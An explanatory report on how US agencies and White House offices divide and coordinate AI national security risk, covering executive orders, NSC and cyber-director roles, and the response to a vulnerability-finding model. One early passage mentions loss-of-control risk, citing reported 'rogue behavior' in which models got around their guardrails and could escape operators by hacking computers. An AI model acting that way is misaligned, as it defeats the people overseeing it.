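# How the US government coordinates on AI national security risk and reports on it to Congress

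## The offices involved and the risks they divide

AI national security risk is the harm that artificial intelligence could do to a country's security. People might misuse AI systems, thieves might copy them, the systems might fail or escape their operators' control, and a rival country might use its own for military purposes. In the United States, no single agency has authority over all of these risks. Several White House offices, at least half a dozen departments and the intelligence agencies divide the responsibility, and they coordinate through meetings, presidential directives and shared tasks. Congress funds their work and wrote most of the laws that give the agencies their powers, but it learns about that work mostly through hearings and the reports it requires by law.

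### The kinds of risk

Among AI national security risks, the US government focused mostly on cyberattacks in 2026. A model that writes software well can also find flaws in software, including those that an attacker could use to break into a computer system.

Models might also help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, gives both sides of the dispute over how close this is. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects AI to have far-reaching effects on biology soon. Skeptics reply that biology requires much more physical work than hacking does, so a capable model helps its user less.

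Theft is another risk. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is far cheaper to copy than to build. An adversary can copy one without access to the developer's files through distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and training a clone on the answers.

A rival's military AI would be a danger even if every American model stayed safe and secret, and American officials mostly have China in mind. The last risk, loss of control, could arise without any adversary. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists developments that made the administration rethink its hands-off policy, including evidence of "rogue behavior", in which advanced models got around the guardrails their programmers had set.

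These kinds of risk overlap in practice. A stolen model can be used in a cyberattack, and a system that escapes its operators may do so by breaking into someone's computers. This overlap is one reason nobody has managed to assign each kind of risk to a single agency.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the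 flaw. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

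The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of big banks to the Treasury to warn them, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of bank chiefs at five. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports.

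Suppose such a model finds an exploitable flaw in software that thousands of banks run. Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector, so it has to be involved. The people with the best technical knowledge to judge whether the model is as dangerous as it looks work at the National Security Agency, a testing unit of the Commerce Department and the Energy Department's laboratories. The same software may well run in hospitals and water utilities, whose defense the Department of Homeland Security coordinates. If a criminal uses the flaw, the FBI investigates and the Justice Department prosecutes. If a Chinese company is about to have an equally good model, the intelligence agencies ought to be the first to know. If the government wants to keep foreigners from using the American model, it needs export controls, which Commerce administers. Commerce used them in June 2026 to restrict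 foreign access to a frontier model.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides responsibility for AI national security risk among Treasury, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and several other bodies. It divides the work because no agency can simply do another's part. Each gets its powers from laws that Congress wrote to address other subjects, such as banking, espionage, trade or crime.

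That order came on June 2, less than two months after the Mythos announcement, and it marked a change of direction. In January 2025 President Trump had told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and his action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race that light regulation would help America win. Mythos triggered the change in policy on cyberattacks, but other developments contributed. Klare gives weight to a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Experts also soon saw that restricting access to one model would not be enough, because other developers, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or shortly would. By October Anthropic was offering newer Mythos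 models to security professionals who passed its checks.

### What each office does

Ten offices come up repeatedly in this work. The first four belong to the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that support the president.

- The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's statutory forum for security policy. Its staff, under the National Security Advisor, prepares decisions that cut across departments.
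- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal policy on them. It issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy. Congress created it in 2021, and it has only a few dozen staff.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) puts together the president's budget and oversees how agencies carry out his program. It also passes draft executive orders around the agencies for comment.
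- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community. On AI, the director leads in setting priorities for what the agencies collect and analyze about foreign models and their uses.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center works with companies on securing their models, and its director also commands the military's Cyber Command.
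- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and guides the operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors. It can issue directives that civilian agencies must obey; one from 2026 gives them three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers, looking at cyber and biological capabilities among others. It has also tested foreign models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek V4.
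- The Treasury Department looks after the security of banks and the rest of the financial sector. It had very little to do with AI policy before Mythos.
- The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and, at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, deep CBRN expertise and classified facilities. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes its other AI task, which is to join those computers and the government's scientific data into one system for research.

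An office's duties don't reliably indicate its capacity to carry them out. CISA took on more AI work in 2026 after losing about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. The set of offices involved also changes. Few observers at the start of 2026 would have included Treasury, and a shock in biology instead of software would probably give a larger role to health and biodefense offices that now have a small one.

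### Statutes, executive orders and memoranda

An agency can get an AI task from Congress or from the president, and a good deal depends on which.

Congress makes a statute by passing a bill that the president signs, or by overriding a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Only another statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. It can bind anyone under American jurisdiction, including companies, private citizens, agencies and, within constitutional limits, the president.

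The president can issue an executive order alone. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power delegated by Congress. Most orders direct how executive officials do their jobs, and they affect companies and citizens through what those officials then do.

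Agencies usually negotiate the text of an executive order. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, OMB handles the draft and the Justice Department checks that it is lawful. Former officials describe agencies arguing over exact wording, commonly through three drafts and three rounds of comments. But the procedure is only an executive order, and a president who skips it faces no legal penalty.

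A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress. President Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Overturning an order is harder for Congress. *Presidential Directives* (2019), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains that when an order rests on delegated power, Congress can revoke it, change the underlying statute or refuse money to carry it out. When an order rests on the president's own constitutional powers, Congress may have no right to repeal it, and a court challenge may be the only way to stop it. Even when Congress can repeal an order, the bill goes to the president, who is unlikely to sign it if the order is his own. Congress can also write an order into statute, which prevents the next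 president from undoing it alone.

An executive order also cannot provide money or new legal authority. Executive Order 14409 applies only within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations". Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws and fix them. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the department had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

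A national security memorandum is, for most purposes, an executive order under another title. The president issues it to direct the executive branch, and a later president can replace it. The name changes with the administration. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda. The main difference is that executive orders that affect the public must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, while many national security directives stay classified for years or decades, so outsiders may not know what the president has told an agency to do. NSPM-11, which Trump issued on June 5, 2026 to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, is public.

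### Two changes of name

In September 2025 Trump issued an order giving the Department of Defense the additional name Department of War. The department's legal name is set by statute, which a president's order cannot change, so the new name is only what the Congressional Research Service calls a "secondary designation". Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported in December 2026 that neither chamber's final version of the annual defense policy bill would make the new name permanent, although Republicans in both had voted for the change earlier. Presidential directives therefore refer to the Secretary of War and the law refers to the Secretary of Defense, but both titles mean the same official.

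A year later, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order dated September 29, directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Super Intelligence Force, a body led by DNI Jay Clayton, also has the new term in its name. Carter (2026) reported its launch in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

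The order changes the label to "Super Intelligence" but keeps the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a still hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field. So a federal paper on Super Intelligence may well be about a program that flags suspicious card payments. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to send Congress wording for an updated definition.

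Nobody outside the executive branch has to follow the order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term, and that Representative Ted Lieu predicted Congress would keep it too. Even federal departments have followed the order inconsistently. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

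### How Congress oversees the executive

A president can assign AI tasks to agencies without a vote in Congress, so legislators rely on other ways to learn what agencies do and to change it.

Control of spending is the strongest of these. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress can attach conditions or bar spending on a particular purpose. Congress also passes a defense policy bill every year, the National Defense Authorization Act, to which members attach instructions for the Pentagon and often for other agencies. Members often add AI provisions to this bill because it is hard to do without, but it can still stall. In early December 2026, the House and Senate had failed to agree on a common text.

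Committees also question officials in public or closed hearings, and they can subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate has further influence because it must confirm the directors of OMB, OSTP, CISA and national intelligence, as well as the National Cyber Director, and senators can use the process to obtain commitments. The National Security Advisor does not need Senate confirmation. The Senate also loses some of this influence when acting officials fill these posts, because they have not been confirmed for the job. In mid-2026 CISA, which leads civilian cyber defense, was on its third acting director and had no recent Senate-confirmed one.

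Oversight works better when legislators already know roughly what to ask, but much of the information they need about AI is classified, highly technical or only a few weeks old. Congress therefore writes reporting requirements into law. These require an executive official to send it specified information by a specified date.

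## What White House coordination means: the National Security Council, OSTP and the National Cyber Director

A report to Congress usually comes from one official, but a report on AI covers the work of many agencies, which someone in the executive branch must first bring together. For AI national security risk, three White House offices do most of this: the National Security Council (NSC) with its staff, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). All three are coordinators, but they have less power than that word suggests.

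### What a coordinator can and cannot do

Coordinating agencies means getting officials who answer to different bosses to act on a common position. A coordinator convenes the agencies and reconciles their views but has no authority of its own to order them to act. Suppose the NSA learns that a new AI model has found a flaw in banking software. The NSA wants to keep the flaw secret while it investigates, but Treasury wants to warn the banks at once. A coordinator can call both to a meeting, ask each to put its case in writing, and propose a compromise. If that fails, it can take the question to the president, but it cannot itself make the NSA share what it knows.

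Command is the power to give orders that others must follow. The president has it over executive officials, within the law, and a cabinet secretary has it over a department. Working in the White House does not confer it. The National Cyber Director, for example, works for the president but cannot give civilian agencies binding orders, as CISA can. Advice differs from both command and coordination because it goes to the president, who may ignore it, and requires nothing of the agencies. Control of budgets is another form of influence. OMB decides, on the president's behalf, how much money each agency may request from Congress, so it can often change what an agency does without giving an order.

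A White House office may hold some of these five powers:

- The power to convene is the right to call agencies to a meeting and set the agenda. All three offices have it. The NSC can use it on nearly any security question, OSTP mainly on research and ONCD on cyber policy.
- The power to clear documents lets an office see, and sometimes block, what an agency is about to publish. None of the three founding laws grants it in general, but presidents grant it for particular documents.
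- The power to review budgets is weaker than control of them. OSTP helps OMB examine research spending, and ONCD comments on agencies' cyber spending plans. The NSC has no budget role in its founding law.
- The power to settle disputes belongs to the president. Committees of the NSC can settle one for him, but only by consensus.
- The power to direct is one that none of the three has. Their staff often pass on the president's wishes, and agencies usually comply, but the authority is his.

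White House staff have sometimes gone beyond coordination and taken command. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, NSC staff helped run secret arms sales to Iran. The Tower Commission investigated and recommended in 1987 that the staff act as honest brokers between departments and stay out of operations. Curlee (2026), who was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the Trump White House removed her in April 2025, tells this history in *The Purge*. She also recalls that former defense secretaries Robert Gates and Leon Panetta accused President Obama's NSC staff of micromanaging the agencies and contacting military commanders directly.

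### Three founding laws

Congress created the NSC in 1947, when it judged that security policy had become too complex for any one department. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3021*, the council advises the president on how to integrate domestic, foreign and military policies, assesses the country's objectives and risks, and recommends policies on matters that several departments share. The verb "coordinate" appears only once in its list of functions, in a clause on foreign influence campaigns that Congress added in 2018, and the council must do that coordinating "without assuming operational authority". The section puts a "civilian executive secretary" at the head of the staff and does not mention the National Security Advisor.

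Most of the NSC's coordinating role therefore comes from the president, and new presidents usually issue their own memorandum on it. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), or NSPM-1. It describes the council, with its committees and staff, as the president's "principal means for coordinating" the departments on national and homeland security.

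OSTP dates from 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections that follow it, the director's main function is to advise on the scientific and technological side of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government, and national security is one of the subjects listed. The director also helps OMB review research funding across all agencies each year and helps the president coordinate federal research programs. None of these functions obviously covers a question such as who should test a commercial AI model before its release, but the law lets the president assign the director others. The director usually also holds the title of Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (the "science adviser"), and Trump has assigned AI tasks to the holder of that title.

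The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the newest of the three bodies. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, traces its origin to a White House cybersecurity coordinator appointed by George W. Bush. Obama kept the post, and the first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel on national cyber strategy, argued that the job should be established by law. Congress then created ONCD in a law that took effect on January 1, 2021. Representative Jim Langevin, who championed the office, wanted a director with "the policy and budgetary authority to reach across government".

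Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy, including policy on emerging technology that could strengthen or weaken the country's defenses, which plainly includes AI. The director also leads coordination of both national cyber strategy and the response to major attacks. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads whether they fit the strategy, but agency heads are not required to change proposals that don't.

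A closing clause leaves every agency head's authority unchanged and keeps the National Cyber Director from directing investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. The president can also dismiss the director at will. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that none of the director's many duties goes beyond the advising and coordinating that most presidential aides do.

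With OMB, ONCD published a list of cybersecurity priorities that agencies were to follow in their fiscal 2026 budget requests. The Record's *‘We have to prioritize cybersecurity’ within federal budgets, outgoing cyber czar says* (2025) describes the list as intended to be a powerful new oversight tool. When Harry Coker, the director who oversaw it, left in January 2025, he said the office still needed more influence over federal cyber spending, according to Defense One's *US has ‘a lot of work to do’ on network defenses* (2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, blamed ONCD's limited effectiveness on turf battles with the NSC and on agencies that refused to align their budgets with ONCD's directions (FDD, 2025). It also said ONCD had more room to lead on everything other than offensive operations, because those were occupying the NSC's cyber team.

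### The ladder of committees

The NSC coordinates through four levels of committee. Curlee credits this design to Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's National Security Advisor, and every administration since 1989 has kept it in some form. NSPM-1 sets out Trump's version.

The National Security Council (NSC) system has four levels, listed here from lowest to highest. The Policy Coordination Committees, where officials of about assistant secretary rank meet under an NSC staff member, work out options and follow up on decisions. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that a question is ready for decision. The National Security Advisor chairs the Principals Committee, which consists of cabinet members. The president chairs the full council.

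If the government were considering a proposal to let allied governments use an American frontier model for cyber defense, a Policy Coordination Committee would draft two or three versions. The deputies would test them and send the ones that held up to the principals. The principals can decide a matter that does not need the president, but only by consensus, which NSPM-1 defines as every voting member present voting for the same option or formally abstaining. One formal objection from a voting member is enough to send the matter up to the council, where the president can decide it. A member who thinks the record of a decision is wrong has three business days to dispute it in writing and can then appeal to the White House chief of staff.

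The Treasury and Energy secretaries are members of the National Security Council by statute. The Commerce Secretary, whose department tests frontier models and runs export controls, is not a member, and neither is the head of OSTP. The statute allows the president to invite the National Cyber Director, but NSPM-1 does not list the director as a regular attendee at any level. The National Security Advisor can add any senior official to a meeting, so all three may well attend when AI comes up, but they would do so as guests, and only voting members have a right to propose agenda items.

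### The NSC after 2025

Much of this committee structure soon existed mainly in name. In May 2025 Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out to cut the NSC's staff of about 350 roughly in half, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A senior official complained about committees that fed into other committees and said the "bottom-to-the-top approach" was going away.

The cuts went deeper among policy experts, who do the coordinating. Curlee counted 186 policy staff at the end of Biden's term and about 119 late in Trump's first. In June 2025 there were fewer than 50. Congress limited the NSC to 200 professional staff in 2016 but never set a minimum. The White House had already sent home 160 detailees, career officials on loan from other agencies, on the third day of the new term. In April it dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology, a Trump appointee.

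Supporters of a small NSC had openly argued for it, including Robert O'Brien, National Security Advisor in Trump's first term, who proposed a policy staff of 60, the same number President Eisenhower had (Bowman and Ordoñez, 2025, *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*). *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reports that the White House started hiring again later in 2025. But Curlee wrote in July 2026 that the regular meetings at assistant secretary level had never resumed. She is not a neutral source, because she lost her job in the purge she describes, but the administration's own officials had announced that ending these meetings was a goal.

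Rubio has run the NSC since May 2025, at first as acting National Security Advisor. Curtis (2026), in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*, reports that he formally received the title in September 2026 while remaining Secretary of State. Holding both jobs makes it harder for him to mediate impartially between agencies. For example, if the State Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed over how much to tell allies about a foreign AI model, Rubio would chair the meeting while also running the State Department.

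### How two memoranda divide AI between the NSC and OSTP

Neither the 1947 law nor the 1976 law assigns AI to anyone, so the division of labor between the NSC and OSTP depends on presidential directives. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set out how agencies should test frontier models, protect them from spies and use AI themselves. In June 2026, Trump rescinded it and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers much the same subjects but switches the roles of the White House offices. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

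Both texts give many tasks to "national security systems", meaning the computer systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

| Matter | NSM-25 (October 2024, rescinded) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for using AI in national security systems | The NSC's Deputies Committee approves a framework. Departments write their own guidance and show it to the National Security Advisor before issuing it. | OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, issue a policy in coordination with the science adviser. |
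| Baseline security practices for AI | The NSA director issues minimum guidance. | The DNI, the Secretary of War and the NSA director draft a strategy. The science adviser, OMB's director, the National Cyber Director and the National Security Advisor review it before publication. |
| Computing power | Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies consider AI when they plan facilities. | The science adviser and OMB's director jointly write a roadmap. |
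| Waivers | Agencies set up their own process for exempting "high-impact" uses of AI from safeguards. | Agency heads report exemptions for barred suppliers to the science adviser and the National Security Advisor within 30 days. |
| Progress | Seven departments and offices report to the president every year, through the National Security Advisor. | The public text has no general requirement. |

NSM-25 gave the National Security Advisor a role in nine provisions, from convening agencies on visas for AI specialists to receiving a yearly list of the government's riskiest uses of AI. It gave OSTP a role in two, both about research in biology and chemistry, and the National Cyber Director no role. In the public text of NSPM-11, the science adviser appears in seven provisions, the National Security Advisor in three and the National Cyber Director in two. In one of those two, the National Cyber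 Director and the science adviser, but not the National Security Advisor, review new methods for testing AI that the Pentagon and the DNI write.

This looks like a transfer from the NSC to the science adviser and OMB, though the science adviser did not inherit the same powers. The NSC had so few experts that it could hardly have done what NSM-25 required. Under NSM-25, the framework on AI risk needed approval from the Deputies Committee, which has a chair and a way to send disputes upward. NSPM-11 sends the new security strategy to four White House officials for "review", but it does not put one of them in charge and sets no rule for what happens if one objects. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies write the first draft, which gives them considerable influence over the final version.

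The Commerce Department's role shrank the most between NSM-25 and NSPM-11. NSM-25 made the department's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, the government's main point of contact with AI developers and had it report test results to the president at least once a year. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary.

The waiver clause in NSM-25 let agencies exempt a use of AI from safeguards such as human oversight or continuous monitoring. The one in NSPM-11 covers contracts with suppliers. NSPM-11, issued a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off or degrade a system the military depends on. An agency that still needs such a company can waive this requirement for up to a year, but the agency's head must personally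 report the waiver.

The lack of required progress reports is probably the difference that matters most to a coordinator, who cannot reconcile agencies' work without knowing whether it has been done. NSM-25 required yearly progress reports for at least five years. The first was due in July 2025, after Trump had rescinded the executive order on which the memorandum was based. NSPM-11 sets many deadlines, mostly of 90 or 120 days, but its public text does not require an overall report on whether agencies met them. A classified annex may require one, and the new policy on national security systems must include its own reporting requirements.

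### The order Trump pulled in May 2026

The response to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 was close to an ideal case for a White House coordinator. The model posed a cyber danger that crossed agency lines, and Congress had created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) to deal with such dangers.

Treasury Secretary Bessent took the lead instead. Frazier, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that Bessent pushed for an executive order partly because he thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and other critical infrastructure. The resulting draft directed several agencies to help vulnerable organizations prepare for AI-assisted attacks and provided for testing the most capable models before release.

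Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony in May but called the ceremony off hours beforehand, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI and crypto czar, who said he was speaking for the industry. Sacks argued that developers were already cooperating, since Anthropic had shared Mythos with parts of the government and leading companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models. He also argued that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing. An industry representative called the process "a mess".

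Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who found it slightly weaker than expected. Frazier's article, published the day Trump signed the order, describes it as on the back burner. Another draft order circulated inside the administration and would have set up a self-regulatory organization for companies that build frontier models. It stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

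The government agreed on a policy quickly for an executive order that involves so many agencies, but without much visible help from the office whose job this was. FDD had expected ONCD to fill the gap left by the NSC, but on AI, Treasury filled it instead.

### Authority, access and the president's freedom

Frazier partly blames Cairncross's background. Cairncross told the Senate he had no technical training in cyber, though Chris Inglis, the first National Cyber Director, endorsed him and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. Frazier also points to limited resources, since Trump's budget would hold ONCD at 85 employees and cut its funding by $3 million. But he mainly blames the design of the office, which has a government-wide mission and very little authority to carry it out.

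When ONCD was new, John Costello and Mark Montgomery wrote that the law gave the director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president", and that the director's influence would depend on how close he was to the president and how much the president trusted him. The NSC's history supports their view. Condoleezza Rice chaired the formal process as George W. Bush's National Security Advisor, but Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld, who both had influence with the president, frequently bypassed it.

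The events of May 2026 show more about access to the president than about formal authority. Bessent had the legal powers of a cabinet department and a statutory seat on the NSC, but he got no more warning than Cairncross. Sacks no longer held the White House post and had no formal authority over the order, but he could reach Trump. Even if Congress had given ONCD power over every agency's cyber work, Trump could still have taken the call and canceled the ceremony.

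Cairncross may also have disagreed with Bessent. Some cyber experts thought the alarm over Mythos was premature, and a director who shared that view would have had reason to go slowly. Frazier finds this hard to reconcile with Cairncross's written answers to the Senate, which favored a "robust information exchange" between government and companies. But the draft order also covered testing before release, and Cairncross could have supported sharing information while having doubts about testing. The evidence for his reluctance comes from unnamed sources, at least some of whom wanted a different policy or a different director.

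There is a serious case for letting the president decide how the White House coordinates. He answers for the executive branch, and he will take advice from people he trusts regardless of the organization chart. Congress can give an adviser a title and a staff, but it cannot make the president listen. Congress has mostly accepted this and taken what Costello and Montgomery call a "relatively light touch". Administrations of both parties have opposed laws that would prescribe the NSC's structure, and even the Tower Commission advised against such a law after Iran-Contra.

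The officials who cut the NSC also argued that a smaller one would let the government act faster. They cited the lifting of sanctions on Syria in May 2025, when Trump announced his decision and the secretaries concerned told their deputies to carry it out. One official told Axios that elaborate committees were for presidents whose secretaries fought each other, and that Trump's did not. A year later, Bessent and Cairncross fell out over AI. Trump also already knew what he wanted on Syria, but apparently not on Mythos, since he agreed to sign an order, dropped it and then signed a weaker one.

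Curlee objects that without a working process, each department follows its own preferences and the president loses options without noticing. Her main example is the war with Iran in 2026, when the administration had no adequate plan for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. By her account, though, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran might close it, so a fuller committee process might have done more to improve the preparations than to change the decision.

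A statute can keep an office in existence. The first Trump administration could abolish the White House cybersecurity coordinator because no law required one. The second could shrink the NSC's staff because the law sets only a maximum, but it cannot abolish ONCD without Congress. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it did for the US Trade Representative on trade, along with more power over cyber spending. The spending power would have made no difference on the day Sacks called, but it would probably change more than the formal responsibility, because agencies prepare budgets every year whether or not the president is paying attention to cyber policy.

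## What it means to be the lead agency

A White House coordinator cannot order agencies to act, so a president who wants a task done usually also names a lead agency. A law or presidential directive makes the lead agency answerable for a task that several agencies share, but the lead agency cannot command the others. If Treasury leads a project and the NSA sends nobody to the meetings, the Treasury Secretary can do little more than complain to the White House. The Treasury Secretary still has to explain why if nothing has been produced by the deadline.

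### Four jobs that share a name

People who argue about which agency leads on AI often mean different things by the word, which can refer to any of four jobs.

- The agency that answers for delivery has to produce a result by a certain date, with whatever help it can get from the others.
- The official who makes the final determination hears everyone's views and then decides the question.
- The agency that holds the expertise has the people, computers and secure rooms to do the technical work.
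- The agency that is the contact for outsiders takes the call when a company has something to report or wants to know the rules.

One agency can do all four jobs. The FBI comes close when hackers break into a company. It takes the call, has the investigators, decides how to run the case and answers for the result. For frontier models, the jobs are split among agencies, and none clearly holds the last of the four. Biden's 2024 memorandum had given that job to the predecessor of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to "engage the Federal Government" about their models but does not name an office.

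### The wording that assigns a task

Some documents name the lead agency explicitly. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, for example, uses the words "Led by" when it recommends that the Commerce Department, through CAISI, study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". Executive Order 14409 never uses the phrase "lead agency", so readers have to infer which agencies lead from its wording, mostly from four expressions.

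The order assigns a duty by naming the official who "shall" carry it out. For example, the Treasury Secretary "shall form" a clearinghouse for software flaws, so Treasury is the lead agency for that task. The duty is binding, but only the president can enforce it, because the order's closing provisions rule out any right that a company or citizen could enforce in court.

The word "through" identifies which part of a department does the work. The order tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to act "through" the director of CISA, the department's cyber defense agency. The secretary remains responsible but cannot assign the work to another office in the department without departing from the order.

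"In consultation with" obliges the lead to ask for another official's views before acting, but not to accept them. The order sets no form or minimum time for consultation, so a phone call the evening before might be enough. Treasury, for example, must consult the National Cyber Director about the clearinghouse. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the clash between Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross over AI had deepened. If they disagree about the clearinghouse, Bessent could satisfy the order by listening to Cairncross and then doing what he had planned.

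"In coordination with" suggests more than "in consultation with". Agencies that coordinate are supposed to work together and settle their differences before anyone acts. Under the order, OMB must look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws "in coordination with" Cairncross and CISA. But the order doesn't define consultation or coordination, and it has no rule for what happens when coordination fails. Drafters normally write "with the concurrence of" to give another agency a veto, and the order doesn't use that phrase.

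### Who leads on what under Executive Order 14409

The order's main tasks for outside and civilian systems look like this. The deadlines run from June 2, 2026, when Trump signed it.

| Task | Lead | Officials the lead must consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directives and other guidance on the cyber defense of civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB's director, the National Security Advisor, the National Cyber Director | July 2 |
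| Clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | The National Cyber Director; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA), jointly | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the science adviser; Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST | August 1 |
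| Designation of covered frontier models | The NSA Director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director, others from Defense as appropriate | None for individual models |
| Voluntary framework for government access before release | The same three departments as for the benchmark | The same officials as for the benchmark | August 1 |

The benchmark is a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

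The sentence that gives the NSA Director his power is badly drafted. The order tells the three departments to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, adds a clause about sharing assessments with developers, and then gives "such a determination" to the Director. Horizon and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) take this to mean that he decides which models count. It could also mean that he sets the threshold. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to the White House in June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina takes it to mean that the Director decides when to share assessments with developers. Horizon's reading fits the rest of the order best, since developers are supposed to be able to ask whether a particular model qualifies. If the Director also set the threshold, he would have far more power than the joint assignment to three departments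 implies.

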